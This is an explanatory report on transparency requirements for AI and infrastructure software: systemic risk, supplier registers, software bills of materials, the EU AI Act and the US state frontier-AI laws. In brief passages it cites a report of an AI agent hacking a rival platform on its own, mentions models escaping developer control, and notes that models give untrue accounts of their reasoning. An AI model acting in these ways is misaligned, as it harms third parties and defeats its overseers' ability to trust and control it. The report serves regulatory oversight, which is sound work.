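# Algorithmic transparency requirements for AI and infrastructure software that many depend on

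## What algorithmic transparency means and why systemic risk calls for it

Algorithmic transparency is the principle that people who use, oversee or are affected by software should be able to find out how it works and how its owner uses it. The principle dates from the 1970s, when automated credit scoring spread, and the phrase comes from a 2016 paper by Nicholas Diakopoulos and Michael Koliska on algorithms in journalism. Much of the debate has concerned decisions about individuals, such as who gets a loan or a job interview. Lawmakers now apply the principle to operating systems, cloud platforms and general-purpose AI models that thousands of organisations run at once. General-purpose models can do many kinds of task, and other companies build them into their products. A transparency requirement is a legal duty to give specified information about such software to a regulator, an auditor,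 a customer or the public.

### What to show, to whom, when and in what detail

An owner can disclose information about its software without publishing the source code (the human-readable instructions from which a program is built). The Institute for Ethics in AI's *The Black Box is Usually a Choice* calls treating transparency as all or nothing the most common mistake in the debate. Anyone drafting a transparency requirement has four questions to answer.

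The first is what the owner must show. For a system that makes decisions about people, *Algorithmic Transparency as a Principal-Agent Problem* (Cofone and Strandburg, 2026) lists the training data and its sources, the features the system uses and the weight it gives each, the source code, the outcome it predicts, and how that outcome relates to what the decision is supposed to be about. The last item is easy to forget. For example, a hiring tool may predict which applicants resemble past recruits when the employer wants to know who will do the job well. For infrastructure software, which other organisations' services rely on to run, a useful list would instead cover its components, who can change it, and how its maker tests a change before release.

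Transparency also depends on who receives the information. Brookings' *The AI regulatory toolbox* (2023) distinguishes affected individuals, the general public, other businesses and regulators, and notes that a regulator can receive proprietary details in private that a company would not publish. Timing matters as much. An owner can disclose before release, at each substantial change or after a failure. An annual filing provides little information about security software that its vendor updates several times a day.

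Cofone and Strandburg imagine that Amazon has built an infallible model for picking engineers. Amazon would have a reason to hide the model's inner workings from Google and Meta, but little reason to hide its data sources and labels. Cofone and Strandburg would begin disclosure in every case with the system's "error profile", meaning its rates of false positives and false negatives for the whole population and for the main groups within it. Precise wording helps here because, as Brookings warns, a vague duty lets companies choose the statistics that make them look best.

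Transparency differs from explainability, which is the ability to give the reasons for one output. In the United States, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau has said that a lender's legal duty to explain a refusal of credit applies even when an algorithm makes the decision. A lender could meet that duty for every applicant without disclosing that half its competitors rent the same scoring model. A regulator worried about many lenders failing together needs to know which lenders share a model, and explanations of individual refusals don't provide that.

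Accountability means that someone must answer for the result to a body that can impose consequences. It can exist even where transparency is poor. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (Reed, Austria and colleagues, 2026) recounts how the Dutch tax authority's scoring system marked thousands of benefit applicants from certain minorities as suspected fraudsters. The authority argued that no human had personally decided to discriminate and blamed a poorly understood model. The Dutch data protection regulator rejected this defence on the grounds that whoever deploys such a system is answerable for it. Transparency can also exist without accountability, as when a company publishes a great deal but answers to no one.

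### Which kinds of opacity a law can remove

*How the Machine "Thinks"*, a 2016 paper by the information scholar Jenna Burrell, separates three sources of opacity. An owner may keep a system secret to hold off competitors or avoid scrutiny. The people examining it may lack the technical skill to understand it. And a machine-learning system may be so large, and process information so differently from a human, that even skilled people with full access cannot follow how it gets from input to output.

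A disclosure law can remove deliberate secrecy. Although it cannot make its readers skilled, it can send the information to people who are, and a legislature can fund regulators to hire them. A disclosure law can do much less about scale and complexity, because a company cannot disclose an explanation that nobody has. Cecchetti, Lumsdaine and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial intelligence and systemic risk*, a report for the EU body that monitors financial stability, consider it almost impossible, possibly even for developers, to explain why an AI tool produces a particular output. Asking the model does not help much because, as Reed and colleagues point out, a language model will give a plausible account of its reasoning that may have no connection with the truth.

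Cofone and Strandburg think people make too much of inscrutability, because the owner of an inscrutable model can still reveal its data, test results and error rates. This information is useful for finding out how often a model wrongly refuses loans to women, but less so for predicting what it will do in conditions nobody has tested, which a crisis tends to bring.

### How a failure becomes systemic

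Systemic risk is the risk that one failure spreads, or that many systems fail together, so that the harm far exceeds the loss of the part that failed. It arises through three mechanisms, which often combine.

In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed millions of Windows machines, and the damage was widespread because so many organisations ran the same product. Cecchetti and colleagues describe this as a lack of substitutes, where a critical service has so few suppliers that the failure of one affects everyone. They report that around 90% of personal computers run either Microsoft's or Apple's operating system, and cite an estimate that ChatGPT has over 60% of generative AI subscriptions. Even a simple component can pose this risk if many organisations rely on it and cannot switch quickly.

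Many systems can also make the same error while each of them works just as its maker intended. No service goes down and no alarm sounds. If several banks judge borrowers with similar models trained on similar data, they will tend to misjudge the same borrowers at the same time. *The Innovation Tax* (2026), a paper on AI in American banking, calls this algorithmic coupling and writes the correlation between the AI-driven decisions of two banks, i and j, as follows:

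correlation(i, j) = baseline + δ × D(i) × D(j) × VendorOverlap(i, j)

The baseline is the correlation that would exist anyway, D is each bank's use of AI, and δ is the strength of the effect. Because the terms multiply, the extra correlation is zero if either bank uses no AI or if the two share no vendor. Neither bank can work out their vendor overlap alone, since it depends on the other's contracts. The formula is narrower than the paper's definition, which counts shared training data and model architectures as well. Two banks with different vendors could be linked through data that both vendors used, and a register of contracts would not show it.

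Herding among financial firms predates AI. Cecchetti and colleagues observe that risk managers learn the same theory from the same textbooks, and that four providers already hold more than half the market for financial risk-management systems. They think AI may make the herding worse, and say that the bank-to-bank exposure figures in traditional stress tests do not capture it well. Reed and colleagues write that correlated behaviour among humans is always intentional, whereas AI agents (AI systems that act on other systems by themselves) can converge on one strategy without any agreement. The textbook example suggests that they are wrong about humans. Their point about AI agents still matters, because competition law deters firms from colluding but does little about firms that merely bought similar agents.

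Finally, a failure can spread to sound systems. In the simplest case, institutions form a chain, each exposed to its neighbours, and one default damages everyone further down. The chain can cross sectors. Cecchetti and colleagues give the example of an AI system that runs an energy grid or a telecom network, whose failure could paralyse digital payments and trading and cause a financial crisis. AI agents can also spread failures, because they make payments and start transactions on systems owned by others. Reed and colleagues cite a July 2026 newspaper report that an OpenAI agent had hacked a rival platform by itself.

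A regulator needs different information for each of these. A list of who depends on a component is enough to estimate the damage if it fails. To find a common error, someone has to compare models, data and test results across firms, including firms that don't deal with one another. To judge how far a failure might spread, a regulator has to know what each system can reach and who can shut it off.

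### The meaning in finance and the meaning in the EU AI Act

The regulation that set up the European Systemic Risk Board defines systemic risk as a risk of disruption in the financial system that could seriously harm the internal market and the real economy. Hacker, Edwards and Kasirzadeh (2025) stress in *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* that the decades of research behind this idea focus more on interactions between institutions than on the properties of any one institution.

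The EU AI Act defines "systemic risk" differently. Under Article 3(65), the risk must be specific to the "high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose AI models. It must significantly affect the EU market, either through the models' reach or through actual or foreseeable harm to health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society. It must also be able to spread at scale along the value chain, into the products that other companies build on a model. High-impact capabilities are those that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The Act presumes that a model has them if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations (basic arithmetic steps).

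The Act's definition of systemic risk is wider than the financial one in one respect. Carey (2025), in *Regulating Uncertainty*, explains that systemic risk in finance refers to failures that arise inside a network of institutions, while the Act also covers a model's effects on the society around it, such as eroding democratic processes. In another respect, the Act's definition is much narrower. Hacker and colleagues object that a smaller, older model can do systemic harm if enough critical services have built it in, but the Act's wording leaves such a model out. They add that a frontier model can drop out of the definition as stronger models appear, even though the same organisations still depend on it for the same tasks. The definition also excludes infrastructure software that contains no general-purpose model. Carey adds that the category applies to models and not to the finished systems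 in which the harm occurs, so a harmful system may escape close oversight unless it falls into one of the Act's separate high-risk classes.

The Act's approach has some merit, because a legislature needs a line it can apply, and a developer can count training operations before anyone has come to harm. Hacker and colleagues accept such thresholds as a way to choose which companies owe the heaviest duties, because these give certainty and can spare small firms. But they object that the Act treats the threshold as part of what systemic risk is. They prefer the EU's Digital Services Act, which places its systemic-risk duties on platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the Union. Reach is the better measure for a shared component, but the organisations that depend on a piece of software several layers down are much harder to count than a platform's users.

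### The argument for compelling disclosure

Put as premises, the argument runs like this:

1. Regulators cannot see the risk from outside.
2. Owners and operators hold the information that would reveal it.
3. Owners do not bear the full cost of a failure, so left to themselves they will disclose too little.
4. Therefore the law must compel disclosure.

The argument is incomplete without two more assumptions: that whoever receives the information can use it to reduce the harm, and that this reduction outweighs the drawbacks of disclosure.

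Regulators can see some aspects of this software better than others. Cecchetti and colleagues note that the main AI developers are outside the remit of financial supervisors, and they rank the difficulty of monitoring first among eleven features of AI that can worsen systemic risk. Yet outsiders can learn a good deal from outputs. Brookings mentions a group of video makers who, without seeing the code, documented that YouTube appeared to be withdrawing advertising income from videos with LGBTQ-related words in their titles. Contracts, dependencies and untested updates don't leave the same kind of public evidence.

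Owners know things that nobody else knows, but seldom everything that matters. In the supply chain that Reed and colleagues describe, the developer knows a model's failure modes and the firm that uses it knows its eventual uses, but neither knows both. Some risks arise only when the parts are combined, so a duty on one company will reveal only part of the risk. Owners also have an incentive to monitor lightly, because they can then plead ignorance, whereas careful monitoring creates evidence against them. A law that demands only existing records rewards the firm that keeps none. Cofone and Strandburg would require owners to calculate their error rates by the best available methods and disclose them.

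Owners may disclose too little, mostly because other people suffer from their mistakes. Cofone and Strandburg treat the owner as an agent who is supposed to serve the public but has interests of its own. When an owner pleads secrecy, outsiders cannot tell whether it is protecting a real invention or hiding shoddy work, so Cofone and Strandburg conclude that the owner should not decide alone what to disclose. Their cases involve decisions about people and apply only loosely to infrastructure, since an operating system has no rate of false refusals. But infrastructure vendors have a similar incentive. If a vendor's update stops a hospital's computers, the vendor may lose a customer, while the hospital loses a day of operations.

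Liability rules are a useful addition to disclosure but a poor substitute for it. They aim to fix the incentive directly by making owners pay for failures. Cecchetti and colleagues recommend "skin in the game" rules, under which AI providers and users would bear an appropriate share of the risk. But an injured party usually has to show who was at fault, which takes the information that disclosure would provide. Limited liability also caps what a company's shareholders can lose, however many others its failure has hurt.

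A regulator tests the premises by trying to act on them. Mapping which systems are in use and who depends on them shows whether the risk is invisible from outside. Written disclosures, code inspection and model testing show whether owners have the information, and how much of it nobody has. Incident reporting shows whether owners come forward when they would benefit from staying silent. Whether the benefits of disclosure outweigh its drawbacks depends on trade secret law and on whether an inspector can check a proprietary system without publishing it. Whether disclosure reduces harm depends on what regulators do with the information.

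## Finding out which systems are in use and who depends on them

A regulator who worries that one failure could stop many organisations must first find out what they all run. No single firm's file contains the answer. Suppose that each of twenty banks is down on 1% of days, or three to four days a year. If the banks fail independently, the number down on a given day follows the binomial distribution, and the probability that at least ten are down together is:

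P(at least 10 of 20) = sum over k from 10 to 20 of C(20, k) × 0.01^k × 0.99^(20−k) ≈ 1.7 × 10^−15

Here C(20, k) is the number of ways to choose k banks out of twenty. Such a day would occur about once every 1.6 trillion years. Suppose instead that all twenty banks run on one provider that is down on 1% of days, and that the banks never fail for any other reason. The probability is then 1%, and all twenty go down together on three or four days a year.

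An examiner who visited any one bank would see the same downtime in both cases. Comparing outage dates across banks would reveal the difference, but only after the banks had failed together. To see it beforehand, the regulator has to know who supplies each bank.

The list also has to be close to complete, because a regulator who misses one contract can underestimate the probability of a large simultaneous outage by a factor of ten. If nine banks share the provider and the other eleven fail independently, the probability that ten or more are down together is about 0.1%. If a tenth bank also uses the provider, the probability rises to 1%.

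### Supplier registers in European finance

The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied since January 2025, requires banks, insurers and other financial firms to keep a register of their contracts for information and communications technology, using standard templates. For each contract, the firm lists the provider's legal identification code and parent company, the kind of service, and the business functions that rely on it. If those functions are critical or important, the firm also states how hard the provider would be to replace.

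The identification codes make the registers comparable. If one bank wrote "AWS" and another gave the full name of an Amazon subsidiary, a search by name would find two suppliers. With each supplier's code and parent company, an authority can merge thousands of registers and count how many firms depend on one group, a vendor overlap that no bank can work out alone.

The EU authorities for banking, insurance and securities used the registers to identify critical providers. According to *The European Supervisory Authorities designate critical ICT third-party providers* (2025), a statement by the EU's securities regulator, ESMA, the authorities first collected the registers. They then worked with national supervisors to assess each provider's systemic importance, its part in critical functions and how easily customers could replace it. Providers judged critical could object before the final decision.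 The law firm Morgan Lewis explains in *DORA* (2025) that the final list has 19 companies, including the largest cloud providers, data-centre and network operators, and suppliers of technology made for finance. A lead overseer can now demand information from these companies, inspect them and issue recommendations. Clancy and Pielichata (2026) report in *Risk managers question US reach of Dora third-party list* that the authorities' control over cloud providers could still be limited, even though the list includes some EU subsidiaries.

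Incident figures suggest that the authorities are right to look at outside providers. DORA also obliges firms to report major incidents by set deadlines, and the first annual report ties a third of ICT failures to third parties (Walker, 2026, *Third parties cause third of ICT failures, Dora report shows*). Denis Beau of the French central bank told a Paris conference in December 2026 that 60% of major reported incidents in France were linked directly or indirectly to an outside provider (První zprávy, 2026, *Evropské banky v zajetí amerických technologií. Pomůže regulace?*).

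OpenAI and Anthropic are not on the list. Business Quarter's *European regulators consider direct AI supervision* (2026) reports that officials at the same conference said specialist AI developers would probably meet the criteria in future, but gave no timetable. PYMNTS's *AI Providers Could Face Direct EU Financial Oversight* (2026) also describes an extension of the framework that already covers the cloud companies. The legal criteria seem broad enough to cover AI developers, but it is harder to count who depends on a developer, since many customers buy its model as part of another company's product.

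DORA covers only technology. In September 2026, the European Banking Authority issued separate guidelines on suppliers of other services, which Morrison Foerster's *EBA Publishes Updated Guidelines on Third-Party Risk Management* (2026) summarises.

### Components inside the software

Forty banks might buy payment software from forty companies and still share a weakness, because all forty products contain the same free library. A register of contracts would not reveal this. A software bill of materials (SBOM), which is a machine-readable list of the components inside a piece of software, can. In 2021 the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration set seven minimum fields, which most later rules have built on. For a copy of the logging library Log4j inside an invoicing program, they would look like this:

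| Field | Example entry |
|---|---|
| Supplier name | Apache Software Foundation |
| Component name | log4j-core |
| Version | 2.14.1 |
| Other unique identifier | A standard package code that vulnerability databases also use |
| Dependency relationship | Included in the program's reporting module |
| Author of the SBOM | The invoicing program's vendor |
| Timestamp | Date and time at which the vendor compiled the list |

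Log4j, a Java logging library, is the standard example of why it matters to know which systems are in use. In December 2021 its maintainers disclosed a flaw that let an attacker take over a machine by getting a program to log a specially written line of text, sometimes just by typing it into a login form. The library would then fetch code from the attacker's server and run it. Log4j was free and useful, so Java programmers had put it into a vast number of products, and many organisations did not know they were running it.

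A hospital with software bills of materials (SBOMs) on file can search them for the component and versions named in a security notice, then follow the dependency entries up to the finished products. It then checks its own records to see which machines run those products, and asks the vendors whether an attacker can reach the flawed code. A hospital without SBOMs has to scan every disk and write to every vendor, and some vendors refuse to tell customers what their products contain. The US Cyber Safety Review Board, a government panel that investigated the Log4j vulnerability, reported that one federal department spent 33,000 hours responding to it.

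American rules on SBOMs are patchy. A 2021 executive order made SBOMs part of federal purchasing policy, and the White House budget office told agencies in 2022 that they could demand them from vendors. The office withdrew that guidance in January 2026 and left each agency to set its own requirements. The firmest requirement applies to makers of internet-connected medical devices, who have had to give the Food and Drug Administration an SBOM since 2023.

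From December 2027, the EU's Cyber Resilience Act will require anyone who sells software or connected hardware in the EU to draw up a software bill of materials (SBOM), a list of the product's software components. Sellers must keep it in the product's technical file and show it to the authorities on request. But the SBOM need only cover top-level dependencies, meaning the components that the product uses directly. Such a list would often have missed Log4j, a Java logging library with a serious flaw. Google's security researchers found over 35,000 affected packages in the main public store of Java libraries, and in more than 80% of them the flaw was more than one level down. A drafter who wants SBOMs to reveal indirect dependencies like these should require the full chain.

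Under the Act, market authorities may collect the SBOMs for a whole category of products and pass on anonymised totals, so that the EU can see which components it depends on most. The totals will show which library is in the most products, but not who uses those products, because an SBOM lists only a product's contents. A library in one product that every hospital runs may matter more than a library in a hundred products that hardly anyone buys. A regulator needs both SBOMs and a register of customers to tell these cases apart, and the Act does not connect its SBOMs to DORA's registers.

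### Which AI models financial firms use

Banks have long kept inventories of the models they use to price loans and estimate losses. American supervisors asked for them in 2011 guidance. Canada is extending the practice to AI through Guideline E-23, which takes effect on 1 May 2027. Friesen (2026), in *Your AI made a decision, and Canadian regulators want to know how*, reported in July that Canadian banks and insurers had less than a year to show regulators how their AI makes decisions. Under the guideline, the federal financial supervisor expects each institution to record, among other things, who owns a model, whether a vendor supplied it, which uses the institution has approved and what the model depends on.

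An inventory mainly helps a bank control its own models. To find models that several banks share, the supervisor has to compare their inventories, which works only if the banks describe the same thing in the same way, and at present they don't. The Financial Stability Board (FSB), which coordinates national financial authorities, surveyed its members in early 2025 and received 28 responses. According to its report *Monitoring Adoption of Artificial Intelligence and Related Vulnerabilities in the Financial Sector* (2025), some firms that buy a model and then modify it label it "third-party", while others label it "internally developed". If the twenty banks all adapted one model and chose the second label, the supervisor would see twenty separate models.

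The survey found other weaknesses in how authorities monitor AI. Most collect data on adoption, usually by questionnaire, and in most cases firms don't have to answer. Fewer than half collect it every year, and none more often. Only a few collect data on whether AI makes firms behave alike. Part of the problem is the burden of collecting data. One authority attributed its very high response rate to its simple questions, and several others told the Financial Stability Board that they would rather ask a few valuable questions than many.

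Using the FSB's proposed indicators, authorities could count how many firms use each popular pre-trained model, how many critical AI services depend on one provider or on several closely connected ones, and how many systemically important firms use outside AI in critical operations. To judge whether firms could switch, the FSB suggests comparing the price and performance of rival services on public leaderboards. That last indicator looks weak, because a bank that would need months to test a rival model couldn't switch to it during an outage, even if the two models had the same score.

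Counting a model's users also doesn't show whether they will make the same mistake, since two banks may use the model for different jobs. The FSB accepts that its indicators for correlated behaviour are only proxies, because direct ones, such as stress-test results, do not yet exist. It does cite one workaround, a 2024 working paper in which Cheng, Lin and Zhao found that ChatGPT outages coincided with changes in trading volume, price variance and the gap between buying and selling prices. Investors were evidently relying on ChatGPT, though no register recorded it. This method can detect dependence across a market, but it can't identify the firms and only works when there is an outage.

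One of the better counts comes from Britain, where firms told a 2024 survey by the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority that third parties had supplied a third of their AI uses. Three companies accounted for 44% of the model providers they named. The Bank has since discussed provider concentration with industry in its AI Consortium, according to the business magazine Raconteur, and the UK has a regime for overseeing critical third parties. The European Central Bank has put more of the work on firms, urging them in November 2026 to map their dependence on AI and cloud providers and to arrange fallbacks, according to Paperjam's *La BCE alerte sur la dépendance aux géants de l’IA*.

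Supervisors also question firms directly. Constantin (2026), in *US and European regulators question banks about AI agents and cyber risks*, relays a Reuters report that regulators have been asking banks about AI agents, Chinese-built models and plans for recovering from cyberattacks. Direct questions can reveal what a register of contracts misses. For example, a bank may download a model's weights (the numbers, set by training, that determine how it behaves) and run the model on its own machines, in which case it may have no contract with the developer to register. But questioning takes time and is hard to repeat across thousands of firms.

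### Public algorithm registers

Some governments have made their registers public. Amsterdam and Helsinki published the first city registers in 2020, listing algorithms that their officials used. The UK followed in 2021 with its Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard, a form in which a public body describes a tool and its purpose. In 2024 the government made the standard mandatory for central departments, but through policy rather than law. The legal charity Public Law Project objected to this in *Securing meaningful transparency of public sector use of AI*. By then, its own research, including freedom of information requests, had uncovered more than fifty automated systems in government, which it considered a small part of the total. In January 2025, a parliamentary committee found only 33 records on the official site, fewer than the number of systems the charity had found without any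 special powers.

Germany has no national algorithm register, but two platforms partly fill that role. *Marktplatz der KI-Möglichkeiten* (MaKI) lists AI in the federal administration, and *Plattform Lernende Systeme* (PLS) lists AI projects from research and industry. In *Are Algorithm Registers Transparent?*, Peljto, Heilmann and Cerrato (2026) audited both against an existing proposal for a German national register. They turned the proposal's requirements into checklists and used what any visitor could see on the two sites to mark each item as met, partly met, not met or impossible to check from outside. They then grouped the marks under the goals that a register should serve.

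Both platforms covered basic facts such as a system's purpose reasonably well, but they covered risk badly. PLS published no risk classifications. MaKI had fields for data protection impact assessments, but they were empty, without explanation, for every system that Peljto and colleagues analysed. They also found no entries from the Federal Criminal Police, despite credible reports of AI in law enforcement. Participation in MaKI is voluntary. The platform opened in January 2025 with 46 working systems and by May 2026 had 115, along with 205 that were planned, in development or being phased out.

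The audit's charts need careful reading because each checklist item counts equally, so a missing logo weighs as much as a missing assessment of fundamental rights. "Impossible to check" may also cover good practice as easily as bad. The blank fields and the absence of the police are more telling results because they don't depend on the scoring.

The way MaKI classifies systems is just as serious a problem for someone tracing shared dependencies. Its "AI Method" field mixes techniques with fields of application, under labels such as "Semantic AI" and "Information Retrieval", so a reader who exports the entries can't reliably tell which systems are alike. A register's scope can also hide dependencies. European Commission guidelines place linear and logistic regression outside the AI Act's definition of AI, so a register that adopts the definition could omit a simple scoring formula even if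 every benefits office used it. The EU's own database of high-risk systems will keep entries on policing, migration and border control in a section closed to the public.

Registers may still do some good within the offices that fill them in. Peljto and colleagues cite research by Nieuwenhuizen on the Netherlands, where more than half of municipalities had registered nothing and only 5% of entries included a fundamental rights assessment. Yet registration made civil servants consider whether a system was justified and what its legal basis was. This benefits the people affected by an individual system, but does little to show when many offices run the same one.

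### Where the maps fail

The most serious gap concerns suppliers' own suppliers. Suppose ten of the twenty banks in the earlier example run on one provider, but one of the ten buys through a reseller. If that bank's register names only the reseller, the regulator sees nine customers and estimates the chance of a ten-bank failure at 0.1%, when the true figure is 1%. DORA partly addresses this by requiring firms to list the subcontractors behind any service that supports a critical or important function. For other services, firms list only the direct supplier. Generative AI is often one of these other services. The FSB found in 2025 that financial firms were making little use of it in critical functions, and Business Quarter notes that their contract may be with another software company rather than the model's developer. A bank may also come to depend on a service long before anyone reclassifies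 it as critical.

Dependency maps also go out of date. The European authorities collect DORA registers once a year, but a cloud company can change its own suppliers within a day. An SBOM describes one release of one product, so a vendor that ships a new version every week needs a new SBOM every week. Drafters can require updates after specific events, such as a new release or a change of subcontractor. They can also require a timestamp on every entry, so that readers can judge how far to trust it.

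AI adds a problem that more up-to-date lists do not solve. When a product sends its users' questions to a model on someone else's servers, the product contains only a small piece of connecting code, so its SBOM lists that code but not the model. The model's developer can then replace the model and change how the product behaves for every customer, while the SBOM remains accurate. The two main SBOM formats, SPDX and CycloneDX, now have fields for AI models, but vendors have to know which model they are calling and choose to fill them in. Transparency rules should therefore require vendors to name the model and version behind each AI feature, and require developers to tell vendors when they change the model.

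Finally, a good map also helps attackers. An entry for Log4j 2.14.1 shows them which product to try, and a merged register shows which small supplier's failure would bring down the most banks. Supporters of open SBOMs reply that attackers scan for flawed software anyway, as they did within days of the Log4j disclosure. This is a fair answer for software that faces the internet, but a much weaker one for a register of contracts, because nobody can scan the internet to learn which bank relies on which back-office supplier. The EU authorities publish the names of the 19 critical providers but not the registers behind them, and the Cyber Resilience Act does not require anyone to publish an SBOM. The drawback of keeping DORA's registers secret is that only the authorities can look for gaps in them, whereas outsiders could notice that the police were missing from MaKI because anyone can read it.

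## Requiring written disclosures from developers

A regulator who finds that ten banks run on the same AI model will next want to know how the developer built and tested it. The EU and three American states now require developers to disclose this in writing. The laws leave developers much freedom over what to write, and most developers disclosed little when disclosure was voluntary.

### What the EU requires

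Since August 2025, the EU AI Act has required developers of general-purpose models to keep technical documentation that covers each model's architecture and size, training methods, data sources, and the computing power and energy used in training. For models under the Act's systemic-risk rules, developers must also include their test results and describe any adversarial testing, in which testers try to make the model misbehave.

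The AI Office, the part of the European Commission that enforces these rules, and national authorities can ask to see this documentation. Companies that build products on the model receive a shorter document about its capabilities and limits. That document matters for shared dependencies because a software vendor can warn its bank customers only about weaknesses it knows of. Developers that release a model under a free and open licence don't have to provide either document unless the model falls under the systemic-risk rules. A bank that downloads a smaller open model may therefore have no documentation.

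The Act says little about what a good safety document contains. A Code of Practice written by 13 independent experts is more specific, but it binds only the developers that sign it. Others must show that they comply in some other way. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) reports that seven of the 13 developers it covers had signed in full, including Google, OpenAI and Anthropic. xAI had signed in part, and Meta and both Chinese developers had not signed.

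The Code's safety and security chapter applies to models that pose systemic risk as the Act defines it. Each signatory writes a framework setting out how it will assess risks, how much risk it will accept and who is responsible. It then writes a report on each model for the AI Office. The report must explain why the company considers the risks acceptable and what would undermine that judgement, and it must include at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant test so that the Office can judge the results itself. The public gets at most a summary of either document, and only where publication would help others to assess or reduce the risk.

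The Act sets separate documentation duties for developers of high-risk AI systems, including those that score borrowers, screen job applicants or serve as safety components in electricity grids, water supplies and critical digital infrastructure. These developers will have to keep a technical file on the system's design, data, testing and human oversight. Of the systems the Act covers, these come closest to infrastructure that many depend on, but their files are due last. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, July 2026) reports that an amendment postponed the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027, or to 2 August 2028 for AI inside products that already fall under EU safety law, such as medical devices.

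### What California, New York and Illinois require

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, or SB 53, has applied since January 2026. It covers "frontier" models, those trained with more than 10^26 operations, which is ten times the EU's threshold for presuming systemic risk. The heaviest duties apply to developers whose annual revenue, including that of their affiliates, is above $500 million. New York and Illinois use the same two thresholds, according to Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* and KPMG's *State AI Safety Laws* (2026).

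Under the California Legislature's *California § 22757.12* (2025), a large developer must "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" a safety framework. The framework must describe, among other things, the thresholds the developer uses to decide whether a model could pose a catastrophic risk. The developer must also publish a transparency report with each new frontier model. According to Latham & Watkins' *California Assumes Role as Lead US Regulator of AI*, the report covers the model's capabilities and intended uses, the results of risk assessments, any third-party evaluations, and the measures taken to reduce risk. Developers may redact trade secrets. A state emergency office receives incident reports and regular summaries of the risks from models that developers use internally.

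The words "comply with" turn a company's voluntary promises into legal duties. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) lists this as an advantage of the state laws and describes mandatory transparency as the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can. But a company that must keep its promises has a reason to make them vague. SB 53 requires a developer to describe its thresholds but lets the developer choose them.

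New York's RAISE Act largely follows California's law. Phillips-Robins and Singer call the differences minor but meaningful in *With the RAISE Act, New York Aligns With California on Frontier AI* (2026). One of them is a state oversight office, which the GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Divergence and Convergence in AI Regulation* (2026) treats as New York's main addition. Illinois has added yearly audits by an independent third party, which no other American jurisdiction requires. New York's legislature had passed a similar clause, but it was dropped during months of negotiation under heavy industry influence, according to the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026). The Illinois law takes effect in January 2027, but Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) notes that the framework and audit duties start a year later.

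The Illinois auditor will check whether a company followed its own framework, so a company that set its threshold far too high could pass every year.

| Document | Who must write it | Who can read it | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU technical documentation | Developers of general-purpose models, except some open ones | AI Office and national authorities, on request | Since August 2025, with updates |
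| EU training-data summary | All developers of general-purpose models | The public | At release; older models have until August 2027 |
| Code of Practice framework and model report | Signatories whose models pose systemic risk | AI Office; at most a summary for the public | Framework reviewed yearly; a report for each model, with updates |
| EU high-risk technical file | Makers of high-risk systems | National authorities, on request | From December 2027 or August 2028 |
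| California framework | Large frontier developers | The public | Since January 2026, reviewed yearly |
| California transparency report | All frontier developers; only large ones must add risk results | The public | With each new or substantially changed model |
| California summary of internal risks | Large frontier developers | State Office of Emergency Services | Normally every three months |
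| New York framework and reports | Large frontier developers | The public and a state oversight office | From January 2027 |
| Illinois framework | Large frontier developers | The public, plus an independent auditor | From January 2028, audited yearly |

CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* describes an emerging consensus on published safety frameworks and cites bills in Michigan and Massachusetts as further signs of it. But the state frameworks concern catastrophic risk, which the NYU center summarises as mass casualties or property damage to which a model contributes by helping with weapons, attacking by itself or escaping its developer's control. They don't have to consider the risks of shared dependence, such as a popular model leading twenty banks to refuse sound borrowers in the same month.

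### A useful entry and an empty one

A developer's statement that it tested its model for dangerous cyber capabilities before release may be true but useless to a regulator. The table compares an invented example of a useful entry with an uninformative one.

| Item | Useful entry | Empty entry |
|---|---|---|
| Model version | Build of 3 March, the one customers now use | Our latest model |
| Test | Take over a simulated company network of 30 machines with nobody defending it; 20 attempts, each with $200 of computing | Extensive cyber evaluations |
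| Safeguards | One set of attempts with refusals and filters off, another with them on | Not stated |
| Result | 6 of 20 takeovers with safeguards off, 0 of 20 with them on | Performance within acceptable limits |
| Threshold | 4 of 20 with safeguards off triggers extra controls; fixed in January, before testing | No critical threshold reached |
| Decision | The head of security delayed release by three weeks and limited cyber features to verified customers | Released after careful review |

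The model version matters because developers keep changing their models, and a result for the March build may not hold for the June one. The state of the safeguards matters because a test with them off measures what the model could do for someone who steals it or gets around the filters, while a test with them on measures what an ordinary customer could get. A developer that reports only the result with safeguards on may be accurate about customers, but it omits the risk from theft and circumvention.

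A result of zero successes is also weaker evidence than it looks. Suppose the model succeeds on 5% of attempts with safeguards on, and attempts are independent. The probability that all 20 of the developer's attempts fail is 0.95^20, or about 36%. The probability that an attacker succeeds at least once in 100 attempts is 1 − 0.95^100, which is over 99%. A regulator who knows the number of attempts can make this calculation.

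The date of the threshold shows whether the company set its limit before or after it saw the result. The last row names someone who had the authority to stop the release and shows that the result changed something. Companies tend to give little detail in these last two rows. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI had published fuller frameworks as legal deadlines approached, but that these sometimes lacked numerical thresholds, truly independent audits and clear authority to decide.

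### How much developers disclose

The Foundation Model Transparency Index measures what developers make public. "Foundation model" means roughly what the EU calls a general-purpose model. For the 2025 edition, Wan and colleagues wrote 100 yes-or-no indicators: 34 on the data, computing power and labour behind a model, 30 on the model and its release, and 36 on its use afterwards. They asked 23 companies for reports. Seven (30%) agreed, down from 74% the year before (Stanford CRFM, *The Foundation Model Transparency Index*, 2025). The researchers compiled reports on six others from public material, with help from an AI agent. Two people scored every indicator separately and agreed 89% of the time. Each company could then contest its score, which raised the average by almost ten points.

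IBM scored 95 out of 100, Writer 72, AI21 Labs 66, Anthropic 46, Google 41, Amazon 39, OpenAI 35, DeepSeek 32, Meta 31, Alibaba 26 and Mistral 18. Midjourney and xAI scored lowest, with 14 each. The average was 41, down from 58 in 2024.

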